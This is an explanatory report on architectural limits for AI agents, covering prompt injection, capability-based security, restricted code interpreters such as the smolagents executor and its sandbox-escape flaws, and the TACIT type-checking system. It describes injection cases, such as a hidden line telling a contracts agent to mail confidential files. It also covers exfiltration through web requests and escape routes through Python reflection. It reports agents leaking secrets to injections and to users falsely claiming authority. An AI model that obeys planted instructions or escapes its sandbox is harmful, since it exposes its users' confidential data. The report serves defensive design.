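# Built-in limits on AI systems: restricted libraries and architectural constraints on access and action

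## What is a built-in limit, and how does it differ from an instruction?

A built-in limit on an AI system is a restriction that holds regardless of what the system's model outputs. For example, the model may have no way to call a certain function or open a certain file, or it may never have learned a certain fact. An instruction or a trained habit of refusing is weaker, because the model may still do what it was told or trained not to do. Most of the ideas behind built-in limits come from the computer security of the 1970s, when engineers had to let many people's programs share one machine without trusting all of those programs. They have a new use now that companies let language models send mail, run code and edit files on their own.

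### An agent with confidential contracts

Suppose a company wants to compare the contracts it has with three suppliers. It puts the confidential contracts in a folder and asks an AI system to write the differences in price, duration and liability into a summary file. The system is an agent, which is a language model run in a loop so that its output triggers real actions. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. The harness gives the model the company's request and a list of tools, which are functions the harness can run for it. In this case, one tool reads a file, one writes a file and one sends mail. When the model produces text in the form of a tool call, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the summary is done.

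Now suppose one supplier hides a line of white text on the last page of its contract, telling any AI system that reads it to mail the whole folder to an outside address. The model reads that line along with the clauses, and if it obeys, the supplier gets its competitors' terms. This is called prompt injection, where someone plants text in material a model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes nearly the same attack on an email agent, in which a stranger's message hides instructions to collect and forward sensitive mail. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the well-known Chinese cloud provider also sent AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud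 described this as an anti-abuse measure and says it will stop.

The company could try three ways to keep its contracts from leaving. It could tell the agent never to send them to anyone, or use a model whose developer has trained it to refuse requests to send them. It could also give the agent no means of sending anything, which is the only built-in limit of the three.

### Why telling and training fall short

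The sentence "never send these contracts to anyone" reaches the model as text, in the same stream as the supplier's hidden line. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some text as instructions and the rest as data. David C calls these models "inherently confusable" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection.

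Training now helps a good deal. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. But resistance in one setting is weak evidence of resistance in another. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's published test results, reports that 200 attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a constrained coding environment, without any added safeguards. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. Added safeguards lowered that last figure only to 57.1%. A company with a folder of contracts can't easily know which of these settings its own agent resembles, and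 an attacker can use wording that no tester tried.

An agent can also misjudge what is confidential. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes how Cyberhaven, a data security company with an interest in the result, tested five AI models. In simulated publishing tasks, agents with permission to publish outside the company disclosed confidential information in 87 out of 100 cases.

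If the company removes the mail tool, the model still reads the hidden line, obeys it and produces a call to send mail. The harness finds no function of that name and returns an error, so the contracts are not sent even though the attack worked on the model. This protection does not require the company to know how easily the model can be fooled.

Having no means of sending is a stricter condition than having no mail tool, though. An agent that can fetch web pages can leak a contract by requesting an address on the attacker's site that contains the contract's text, a trick the Frontier Model Forum also describes. If the agent can run its own code, that code might open a network connection. The forum's brief cites a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta", which holds that the danger to private data rises sharply when one agent can access that data, reads untrusted content and can communicate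 with the outside. The contracts agent has to read private contracts that suppliers partly wrote, so outside communication is the only one of the three the company can give up.

Without the ability to send email, the agent can no longer send the summary to the colleague who asked for it, so somebody has to do that by hand. The limit also doesn't ensure that the summary is accurate. A hidden line in the document could still lead the model to misreport a liability clause, because the agent still has permission to write the summary.

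Some safeguards sit outside the model but are not built-in limits in the full sense. For example, many developers run a classifier, a second model that flags suspicious text, beside the agent. The agent cannot switch the classifier off, but the classifier can misjudge the text. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes probabilistic controls, such as classifiers, from deterministic ones, such as a fixed restriction on which tools an agent can reach. Its brief recommends using both, because deterministic controls alone may reduce usefulness too much. David C emphasizes deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

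### Permissions, capabilities and the trusted base

Removing one tool is a crude measure, and security engineers have more exact terms for what a program may access. Suppose an employee starts the contracts agent from her own account. The operating system then lets the harness open whatever she can open, including her mailbox and perhaps the payroll. This is ambient authority, the permission a program has merely because of the account or session it runs in. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the software security company Semgrep, credits the term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble and illustrates the problem with a case from a shared computer at the firm Tymshare. A compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. Someone named the billing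 file, which was in the same directory and which users had no right to change, and the compiler overwrote it. Norm Hardy, who analysed the case in 1977, called the compiler a confused deputy because it held permissions from two parties and had no way to determine which to use for a given request.

Semgrep proposes capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and gives the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, compare it to a ticket that proves its holder's right of access. With capabilities, the Tymshare compiler would have received a reference to the statistics file from the operators and one to the output file from the user, who had no reference to the billing file to pass on. The contracts agent would likewise receive a reference for reading each of the three contracts and one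 for writing the summary, but none for the payroll. In a similar example from Semgrep, an agent with a capability to read quarterly reports meets a planted order to delete all files. The agent tries to obey, but the server refuses the call because no capability covers deletion.

AI researchers use "capability" for what a model is competent to do. The Frontier Model Forum uses it that way when it writes of agent capabilities growing, while Semgrep uses it in the security sense, to mean an unforgeable reference. From here on, this report uses "capability" only in the security sense and "ability" for a model's competence.

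The standard rule for granting the agent permissions is the principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the permissions its present task needs. Writers usually cite Saltzer and Schroeder for the principle, but Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, had already credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when something has gone wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder add that a system should work from an allowlist, a list of what is permitted, and refuse everything else, because mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice. If the company forgets to list the third contract, the agent fails to open it and someone notices within minutes, whereas if the company had listed forbidden files and forgotten the payroll, nobody would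 notice until the payroll had leaked.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that applies such a list to a whole running program, restricting the files, other programs and networks that the program can reach. Inside one, the contracts agent would have a folder with three contracts, a place for the summary and no network connection, even if it had a tool for running code.

A built-in limit holds only if everything that enforces it works correctly. Engineers call those parts the trusted base. For the sandboxed contracts agent, the trusted base includes the processor, the operating system, the sandbox and the settings someone entered. It doesn't include the model, which is the real difference between a limit and an instruction. If a company relies on the instruction "never send these contracts", its trusted base includes the model too.

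A built-in limit moves trust from the model to ordinary software, which has faults. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* attributes most real-world failures to the connecting code around the model, though it gives no figures. Saltzer and Schroeder urged designers to keep protective mechanisms small and simple, because a mistake that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, so someone has to find it by inspection. Limiting an AI system that is good at finding such mistakes is harder than the case they had in mind.

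### Where a limit can sit

The company could place its limit at several points between the model and the outside world. Each place asks for trust in something different.

| Place | In the contracts example | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Code library | The agent writes a short program, and the only functions available to it read contracts and write the summary. | The interpreter that runs the program must leave no other route to the machine's functions. |
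| Programming language | The program can reach the network only if someone hands it a capability for the network. | The compiler or interpreter must enforce the rule, and so must every library that touches the outside world. |
| Labels on data | Each contract has the label "confidential", everything derived from it inherits the label, and the mail tool rejects labelled text. | The software must carry labels through every step, and someone must have labelled the contracts correctly. |
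| Permission check on each call | A checker compares every tool call with the list for this task and refuses the rest. | The checker must see every call, and the list must be right. |
| Machine and network | The agent runs on a machine with no connection to the outside. | The isolation software, the hardware and the network settings must all work. |
| The model's own knowledge | The developer leaves a subject out of the training data, so the model has nothing to disclose about it. | The filtering must have caught every relevant document, and the model must not be able to work out or look up the missing facts. |

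The last row fits the example badly because an agent cannot compare contracts it has not read. Withholding knowledge protects only facts that the task does not need. Limits in the other places can be combined, so a flaw in one may not expose the contracts. Two limits that run on the same operating system can still fail together if that system has a fault.

### In-built constraints in the EU AI Act

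*Recital 73* of the EU AI Act, which concerns human oversight of high-risk AI systems, also describes something close to a built-in limit. Under the recital, oversight measures should guarantee, "where appropriate", that a system is subject to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to its human operator. An instruction in a prompt would hardly meet this description, because the model is part of the system and can disregard the instruction.

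A recital, however, is part of the reasoning that precedes a law's binding articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a recital has no binding force by itself, though courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles. The binding text here, *Article 14* as the European Commission publishes it, does not repeat the phrase about constraints the system cannot override. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider may build in oversight measures "when technically feasible", the organisation using the system may carry them out, or both. On that wording alone, a provider might comply without the kind of constraint the recital describes.

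None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets two starting dates for the high-risk rules. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. They apply from 2 August 2028 to what the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* describes as high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. An agent that compares supplier contracts would probably fall into neither group.

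## How does a restricted code library confine a program that a model writes?

In its simplest form, the contracts agent makes one tool call at a time, and each call takes another run of the model. Many agents now write a short program instead, and the harness runs the whole program. Such a program can loop over all three contracts, pick out the prices and keep them in variables.

An agent limited to single tool calls can do only what its tools allow, but an agent that writes programs can do whatever the programming language and its libraries allow. Python comes with libraries for deleting files, starting other programs and opening network connections, so removing the mail tool does little to limit an agent that can still run ordinary Python. The choice of libraries is a safety decision, and it may be the most important one for an agent that writes code.

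### Why developers let agents write code

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, publishes smolagents, a small Python library for building agents. In its documentation, the company argues for code over the usual format for tool calls, a structured list of names and values. *Secure code execution* explains that code lets an agent nest one action inside another, define an action once and reuse it, and store a result such as an image in a variable. Models have also seen a great deal of code in training. The project description of *smolagents* reports that agents using code take 30% fewer steps, and so make 30% fewer calls to the model, and get better results on difficult benchmarks.

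Hugging Face has a stake in that figure, but at least one sceptical outsider found a similar benefit. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, describes an agent that needed to look up eleven network services in a database of known vulnerabilities. It wrote one loop to do all eleven lookups, whereas separate tool calls would have required running the model once for each. Williams notes that repeated runs take time and money, and that an agent can drift from its goal over a long task, although Williams's first reaction to running a model's code without review was that it "sounds risky".

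Hugging Face agrees that giving a model more freedom brings more risk. A model can write a destructive command by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Someone could also tamper with the model before the developer downloads it, though the company thinks this is very unlikely with well-known models.

### Inside a restricted interpreter

An interpreter is software that carries out a program step by step. The ordinary Python interpreter carries out everything that the user's account permits, which is ambient authority again. By default, smolagents uses a replacement called LocalPythonExecutor, which Hugging Face wrote to carry out only a limited set of operations. Suppose the contracts agent has found the three annual prices and writes this program to compare them:

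```python
import statistics
prices = [41000, 38500, 44200]
middle = statistics.median(prices)
for price in prices:
    print(price - middle)
```

The executor first parses the text into a syntax tree, a nested description of the program in which each node stands for one construct. This program has four top-level nodes: an import, two assignments and a loop that contains the `print` call. The executor then works through the tree as follows.

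1. At the import node, it looks for `statistics` in its list of permitted libraries, finds it and loads it.
2. At the first assignment, it builds a list of three numbers and stores it under the name `prices`.
3. At the second assignment, it looks up `median` in the `statistics` library, calls it on the list and stores the answer, 41000.
4. At the loop, it evaluates the inner part once for each price.
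5. At each `print`, it finds the name in a short list of built-in functions that replaces Python's much longer one. It captures the printed text (0, -2500 and 3200), and the harness passes this to the model.

The executor stops with an error at any kind of node that Hugging Face did not write a rule for. Python's usual function for opening files, `open`, is not on the short list, so a program that calls it also fails.

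Hugging Face's documentation gives an example of a program that fails at the import:

```python
import os
exit_code = os.system("echo Bad command")
```

The `os` library lets a program access the operating system and run commands. The command here would only print two words, but a different command in the same line could delete a folder. Both lines are valid Python, so the parser accepts them. When the executor reaches the import node, it does not find `os` in its list and stops with the message "Import of os is not allowed", followed by the libraries it permits. It never evaluates the second line. The model receives the error and can try again, usually with a permitted library.

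By default, that list has eleven entries, according to Williams. They cover subjects such as mathematics, dates and text patterns, and the developer can add more. The executor also limits how much work a program can do. It interrupts a `while` loop after a million iterations, and *python executor*, a module from another project that builds on smolagents, mentions a further cap of ten million total operations. Later versions add a time limit and cut printed output at 50,000 characters by default, according to Hugging Face's *Python code executors* for version 1.26.0. The operation count includes only the nodes that the executor evaluates itself, so a single call to a permitted function adds little to it, however long the function runs.

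### Allowlists and blocklists

LocalPythonExecutor relies mainly on allowlists of operation types, libraries and built-in functions. The alternative is a blocklist, which forbids the items it lists and allows everything else. AG2, a framework for building agents, has a command-line executor that screens code for dangerous commands before running it. The documentation for its *local commandline code executor* describes this screening as baseline protection for people who can't or won't install stronger isolation.

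A blocklist of this sort fails easily because a program can reach the same result in many ways, and the person who writes the list has to think of them all in advance. If the filter searches for a function's name, the program can assemble that name from pieces while it runs, or call a different function that does the same job. With an allowlist, a forgotten entry only makes some harmless program fail, the advantage Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975.

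Python once had a restricted mode that combined the two methods, with an allowlist for libraries and a blocklist for built-in functions. The blocklist had only three names: `open`, `reload` and `__import__`. The Python documentation's *rexec* gives the reason that "by far the majority of built-in functions are harmless", and says the blocklist will grow whenever Python gains a new dangerous function. This depended on someone recognising the danger every time the language changed, whereas in smolagents a new built-in function is unavailable until someone adds it.

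Developers often use both an allowlist and a denylist. Vizro, a toolkit whose AI component writes code for charts, has a published white list of packages and built-in functions and a red list of unsafe operations. Its developers warn that such safeguards "can never be 100% effective". A smolagents maintainer announced in a 2025 post on Hugging Face that the executor would now inspect every value a program produces and reject dangerous functions and modules. This check is needed in addition to an allowlist of imports because a program can get access to a library without importing it.

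### Why Python is hard to restrict from inside

An allowlist alone does not reliably confine a Python program, because Python has reflection, a program's ability to inspect and alter its own objects. Nearly everything in Python is an object, including functions, libraries and data types, and each object links to others. For instance, a number links to its type, and a function links to the variables of the library that defined it. Programmers use these links to build debuggers and testing tools, but a restricted program can also follow them from a harmless object to one that is not on the allowlist.

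In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, the default allowlist includes the `random` library because it only produces random numbers, but `random` uses `os` internally and keeps a reference to it. A program could import `random` and access `os` through that reference. The executor checks for this and blocks it with the message "Forbidden access to module: os". Each such path needs its own check or a general rule that covers it, and every permitted library adds more paths.

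The task is harder still because the executor is a Python program that runs in the same process as the harness and passes real Python objects to the model's code. When that code calls `statistics.median`, the executor evaluates the call, but the ordinary interpreter runs the library's own code with all the permissions of the user's account. The executor therefore has to make sure that no permitted call gives the model's code access to everything the account can do.

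Python once had a restricted mode that let trusted code run untrusted code, using two modules called `rexec` and `Bastion`. Python's developers disabled both modules in Python 2.3, released in 2003, because of "known and not readily fixable security holes". *Restricted Execution*, a page of the Python documentation, gives this warning above an older statement that untrusted code runs in a "padded cell" and "cannot break out of its cell". When a programmer later asked on a Python mailing list whether anyone had fixed the modules, Genellina (2007) replied in *recec & Bastion ?* that they were as insecure as in 2003 and that an old example of a break-out still worked once someone re-enabled them.

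### The flaws in smolagents

The smolagents executor inspects programs more closely than `rexec` did, but it has had similar flaws. In July 2025, OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, listed the first serious one as *CVE-2025-5120* (2025). CVE numbers identify entries in a shared catalogue of software flaws. In version 1.14.0, an attacker could use permitted modules and functions to escape the restricted environment and run any code on the host machine. Hugging Face fixed this in version 1.17.0.

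The entry gives the flaw a severity of 7.6 out of 10, while a second entry for the same flaw, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), gives 9.9. The lower score is based on an attack that needs some action by a user and damages only the flawed component, whereas the higher score is based on one that needs no user action and can do damage beyond the component. Such wider damage is the main concern with a flaw that lets code out of a sandbox, so the higher score seems more accurate on that point.

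A second flaw, which came directly from reflection, followed in September 2025. Python gives special attributes, such as the link from an object to its type, names that begin and end with two underscores. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), the executor checked these attributes incompletely, and an attacker who got a prompt injection past the model could use the gap to escape. Hugging Face's repair was also incomplete. In March 2026 Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) listed a further weakness in the repaired code, with a severity of 6.3 on one version of the scale and 2.1 on a newer one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) adds that a working exploit was public and that the vendor had not responded to an early warning.

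The pattern of these flaws matters more than their number, since all software has flaws and three in under a year would not condemn a web browser. The first relied on features the executor deliberately allowed, the second relied on reflection, and the third remained after the second was repaired. Python's developers had faced the same difficulty when they called the holes in their own software "not readily fixable".

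Hugging Face changed its descriptions of the executor in stages. Its documentation for version 1.13.0 called the executor "a first layer of security" but also "certainly not watertight". For version 1.25.0, the reference page *Python code executors* still called it "suitable for running untrusted code", although the project description for the same version, *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026), said that it "can be bypassed and must not be used as a security boundary". Hugging Face corrected the reference page with version 1.26.0, and the page now says of the executor, "It is not a security sandbox".

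Such wording affects what other developers build. The *python executor* module mentioned above wraps the smolagents executor and describes it as "battle-tested" sandboxing. Anyone who chose the module because of that description would have trusted the executor as a security barrier, which the maker of smolagents now tells people not to do.

The executor still helps prevent accidental damage. If a model's program unnecessarily tries to import `os`, the executor blocks the import. Hugging Face reported in the 1.13.0 documentation that it had never observed damage across many uses. But the executor is not a built-in limit, because some programs can get past it. For untrusted code, the company recommends containers or remote machines, which isolate the whole process from outside.

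### When a permitted library can do too much

Even if Hugging Face repaired every flaw in the executor, a developer could still undo the protection by adding the wrong library to the allowlist, because the program could then do anything that library can do.

Adding `os` to the list obviously defeats the restriction, but the risk from other libraries is easier to miss. Analysts use `pandas` and `numpy` for tables and arithmetic, and both libraries can read and write files because analysts keep their data in them. Williams found that Hugging Face's own course on agents, which had more than 100,000 people signed up, allowed both libraries without a warning. In Williams's tests, an agent with these libraries could read and write files on the machine, including program code, though not on every attempt. Vizro's white list also contains both libraries.

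Even a library with a narrow purpose can cause harm within that purpose. Hugging Face gives the example of Pillow, which processes images. A program that saves ten thousand copies of a picture would fill up the disk without causing an error, because the executor counts operations, not disk space, and ten thousand iterations are far below the limit of a million.

The clearest case is `requests`, a general library for fetching and sending data over the web. Suppose the contracts agent needs today's exchange rate from a central bank's website, so the developer allows `requests`. The agent can then contact any address, and a planted instruction could make it send the contracts to a stranger. NVD's *CVE-2026-2654*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records this weakness in smolagents 1.24.0 as server-side request forgery. In such an attack, an outsider makes a server send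 requests, often to internal addresses that the outsider cannot reach. Miggo's *CVE-2026-2654*, an analysis by a security company, attributes the weakness to the sandbox's design rather than to any single line of code. Once a developer allows `requests`, the executor does not limit which addresses the program may contact.

Anyone who allows a web library should perhaps expect web access, but the developer wanted access to only one page, and the allowlist could only grant the whole library or nothing. Williams recommends leaving the default imports alone and writing a specific tool for each outside service. For the exchange rate, this would be a function that accepts a currency code, contacts the bank's fixed address and returns a number. The function should also check the code against a list of real currencies. Otherwise, a program could send the bank's server a clause from a contract in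 place of the currency code.

### Interpreters that start with no access

Other designers start with an interpreter that has no access to anything and add functions one at a time. Pydantic, a company known for its Python data-checking library, has built one called Monty for code that models write. Its developers wrote it in the language Rust, and it does not contain the standard Python interpreter. The package page for *monty 0.0.21* states that it has "no ambient access to the host" (the software that runs Monty). A program in Monty can reach files, environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and the network only through functions and folders that the host explicitly supplies.

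This changes what a program can find through reflection. In smolagents, the objects around the model's program include the real `os` library, and the executor has to block every path to it. Monty contains no such library, so a program that followed every link between its objects would find only what Monty's developers built and what the host passed in. An attacker would need an error in Monty's code or in one of the host's functions, so the code that has to be trusted is smaller and easier to inspect. Monty is also new, and Pydantic still labels it experimental.

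WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs first made for web browsers, offers a similar starting point for existing software. A WebAssembly program can compute freely but can affect anything outside itself only through functions that the host provides. Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to this format. DSPy, a framework for building software on language models, runs Pyodide inside Deno, a JavaScript runtime with its own permission system. By default, DSPy's interpreter gives the program no access to network domains or environment variables, and the developer passes in tools that the program can call by name. If the developer gives the interpreter files, it copies changes back to the originals unless someone turns this off, so a careless program could still damage an original file, such as a contract. Smolagents had a Pyodide and Deno option in version 1.25.0, but its documentation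 for 1.26.0 no longer lists it.

The two approaches differ in how much of Python they support. Monty runs "a reasonable subset of Python code", according to an early description. Because it contains no standard interpreter and can't load compiled C code, it can't run `numpy` or `pandas`, which depend on both. An agent can use it to loop over contracts and compare numbers, but an analyst's existing scripts will mostly fail. Pyodide runs the full language and can load many well-known packages if someone has built a WebAssembly version of any compiled part.

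Pyodide's breadth makes it slow to start. In timings published by Pydantic, which makes *Monty*, creating a new sandbox and completing one agent run took 1.2 milliseconds with Monty, about 900 with a local Docker container and about 2,700 with Pyodide in Deno. Almost all of Pyodide's time was spent starting up, so the difference would matter less for an agent that keeps one sandbox open. The approaches can also be combined. Willison's *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* describes compiling Monty to WebAssembly, which would still confine an attacker who broke out of Monty.

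In all these designs, the functions that the host supplies run outside the restricted interpreter, with the host's permissions. A function that fetches any web address therefore has the same weakness as `requests`. For the contracts agent, a function that opens any file by name could let the program read the payroll, even if the interpreter had no flaws. A safer function would accept only the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and return the matching contract.

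## Can a programming language make forbidden actions impossible to write?

Monty starts a program with no access, and the host adds functions one at a time. This idea is much older than AI agents, and some programming languages apply it to every part of a program. In these languages, code without network access cannot express a network request. A recent extension also lets the compiler check, before the program runs, that the part that reads the contracts cannot pass them to the part that uses the network.

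### A program can use only what it receives

Levy's *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who worked at MIT on computers shared by many users. Their paper *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966) describes each computation as running within a "sphere of protection" defined by a list of capabilities. Each entry points to one object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, for instance read it but not write to it. The program refers to an object by its position in the list, and the system's trusted core assigns the positions. If the list has only ten entries, a reference to entry 300 doesn't give the program access to any object.

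Mark Miller, one of the two people Semgrep credits with the term "ambient authority", later worked out with colleagues how to apply capabilities to programming languages. Many languages build programs out of objects, which are small units of code and data that call one another. Code needs a reference to an object to call it. In the object-capability model, every such reference is a capability, and code can get access only through one.

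Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two names to the program `cp`. A name is only text, so `cp` has to open the files itself, and for that it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`. `cat` could do this job with no other access, although on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with all of the user's permissions.

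Suppose the contracts agent's program has no reference to the mail function. Miller's *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis from 2006, lists every way in which a program can come to hold a reference:

- It had the reference when the system started.
- It created the object itself.
- Whoever created the program built the reference into it.
- Another object, which already had references to both, passed the reference along in a call.

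The program can create new objects, but it can reach the outside world only through existing devices, such as the network connection. Because "only connectivity begets connectivity", as Miller puts it, the program can get mail access only from the company or from an object the company gave it.

This works only if the language closes every other route. C++ doesn't, because a program can forge a reference by converting a number into one. Java doesn't either, because its objects can communicate through shared global variables even if neither has been given a reference to the other. The model also forbids code from reading another object's private data. Python allows this, which is why a program in smolagents could reach `os` through the `random` library. In an object-capability language, a harmless library can use a dangerous one internally without exposing it.

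Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission from authority, which covers everything a program can bring about, including through other objects. If the contracts program has no network permission but may call a helper that posts any text to a website, it has the authority to leak the contracts. The company therefore has to examine what each object will do on request. It can also hand over a weaker object, such as one with a function for reading a contract but none for changing it.

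Whoever grants a capability can arrange to take it back. For example, the owner of a file can give the program an intermediary that forwards its calls to the file, and later switch the intermediary off. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the common objection that capabilities can't be revoked a misconception.

### What the compiler adds

A program that needs both the contracts and the network, perhaps to fetch today's exchange rate, can leak the contracts even if it receives each reference separately. It holds both references, so it can copy text from the contracts to the network. A sandbox can't prevent this either, because it has to let the program read the contracts and use the network, and the leak is the flow of text between those two operations.

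Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, address this problem with TACIT, a system in which the agent writes its actions as small programs in the language Scala 3. Martin Odersky designed Scala, so the team has a stake in the result. Before a Scala program runs, the compiler determines each value's type, such as text or whole number, and rejects code that uses a value in a way its type does not allow. An experimental Scala 3 feature called capture checking adds to each type a list of the capabilities that the value might use.

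For example, a function that takes text and returns text has the type `String -> String`. If the function also writes to a file called `f`, its type becomes `String ->{f} String`. The compiler works out the list in braces and rejects the program if the function is used where the surrounding code does not permit `f`. A function with no list is pure: it can compute a result but cannot print, write to a file or contact the network. The list remains part of the function's type wherever the program stores or passes the function, so a program cannot hide a capability inside a value that looks harmless.

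### The contracts example in code

Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares confidential contracts. They assume that the model running the agent is hostile and sits on someone else's servers, so the text of the contracts must never reach it. When the agent's program reads a file from a folder that the user has marked as classified, the text arrives inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The wrapper's `map` method applies a pure function to the text and puts the result into a new wrapper. It accepts no other kind of function.

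Suppose the contracts are in a classified folder, and the agent wants to know whether the second supplier's contract mentions unlimited liability:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/work") {
  val contract = readClassified("/work/contracts/supplier2.txt")
  val risky = contract.map(text => text.contains("unlimited liability"))
  contract.map(text => println(text))
}
```

The first line requests a capability for the files in `/work`, which the code between the braces can then use. The second line reads the contract into a wrapper.

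The compiler accepts the line that defines `risky`. The function on that line only searches the text, so its type is `String -> Boolean`, with no capabilities listed, and `risky` becomes a wrapped true or false value.

The compiler rejects the line with `println`. Printing requires an output capability, so the function's type is roughly `String ->{output} Unit` (`Unit` means that it returns no useful value), but `map` requires a function of type `String -> Unit`. Agents wrote lines like this in the team's test runs, and the compiler reported that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}". TACIT runs a program only if all of it compiles, so no part of this example would run until the agent removed the faulty line.

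A line inside `map` that posted the contract to a website would fail in the same way, even if the program had a network capability to fetch the exchange rate. The program can still fetch the rate outside `map` and use it inside, because a plain number carries no capability.

If the agent prints the wrapper, the model receives only the text `Classified(****)`, while the real content appears on the user's screen. The program can also send a wrapped contract to a second model that the user trusts, and the answer comes back wrapped (the next section explains this design). The agent can then save the answer to a classified file, producing a summary without reading it.

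The file permission expires when its block ends. Suppose the agent tries to keep it by returning a function that would read an ordinary file later:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/work") {
  () => access("/work/template.txt").read()
}
```

This function's type lists the file-system capability, which exists only inside the block. The block's result cannot have a type that refers to that capability, so the compiler rejects the program. If the block read the template immediately and returned the text, the compiler would accept it. The same rules apply across a conversation. A file permission from one of the agent's turns is not available in the next, while a wrapped contract remains available and wrapped.

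### Safe mode and the capability library

Ordinary Scala has features for bypassing the type system, which experienced programmers sometimes need. A program could use a type cast, for instance, to relabel a function that writes to a file as a pure one. Scala's *Safe Mode*, a page of the language's documentation, describes a subset of Scala without such features and recommends it for code that agents generate. Odersky and colleagues list six restrictions:

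1. The program may not use unchecked type casts or pattern matches.
2. It may not use Scala's `caps.unsafe` module.
3. It may not use the `@unchecked` annotation, which turns off some of the compiler's checks.
4. It may not use reflection while it runs.
5. It must compile with capture checking on, including the tracking of every change to stored data, and with strict rules for missing values.
6. It may use global objects and functions only if their own code is safe.

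The ban on reflection deals with the main difficulty of the smolagents executor.

A program in safe mode reaches the outside world through a library that exposes the following:

| Library functions | What they let a program do |
|---|---|
| `requestFileSystem` | Read, write, search and delete files under one folder until the block ends |
| `requestExecPermission` | Run external commands from a list until the block ends |
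| `requestNetwork` | Fetch data from, and post data to, a list of named hosts until the block ends |
| `readClassified`, `writeClassified`, `classify` | Read a classified file into a wrapper, save a wrapped value to a classified file, or wrap a new value |
| `chat` | Question a separate model, with a wrapped answer if the question was wrapped |
| `println` and similar | Print, with wrapped values hidden from the agent's model |

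The library is more precise than the import list in smolagents, which could allow either the whole web or nothing. However, the compiler doesn't catch every forbidden action. A path outside the requested folder, for example, causes an error only when the program runs. In the published interface, the agent's program also specifies which folder, commands and hosts it will use. A company that wants to limit those choices has to add the limit to the library, which TACIT allows. The protection for wrapped data does not depend on that limit.

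The shared part of such a library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new domain needs a few hundred more to describe its tools. Odersky and colleagues consider this effort comparable to that of the tool descriptions developers already write.

### Testing the wrapper against leaks

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a secret folder that held API keys (passwords for online services), a database and classified documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, which made 120 trials. Some injections were written to look like system messages or included a claim that the secrets were only test data, and others contained ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files. In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker and there was no injection. The user asked for secrets directly in five of these trials and falsely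 claimed some authority in the other six, for example by posing as an administrator replacing passwords in an emergency.

The team ran these 131 trials with two models, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text, and checked whether any secret appeared in the agent's output. Neither model leaked any secrets when they were wrapped. When they were plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept them in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. Sonnet leaked secrets to two of the users who claimed authority, but never in response to an injection. MiniMax leaked them in response to three injections and to eight of the 11 malicious users.

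The wrapper did not make the agents less useful in this test. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that, without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection. MiniMax completed 90.0% with the wrapper and 88.3% without.

Newer models may well keep plain-text secrets better than these two did. The result with the wrapper should hold for any model, because it depends on the compiler and the library. But the attacks in this test tried to persuade a model to reveal secrets, and none looked for a flaw in the compiler, so the trials are weak evidence of how well the wrapper would protect secrets from an attacker who looked for one.

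### The cost of writing typed programs

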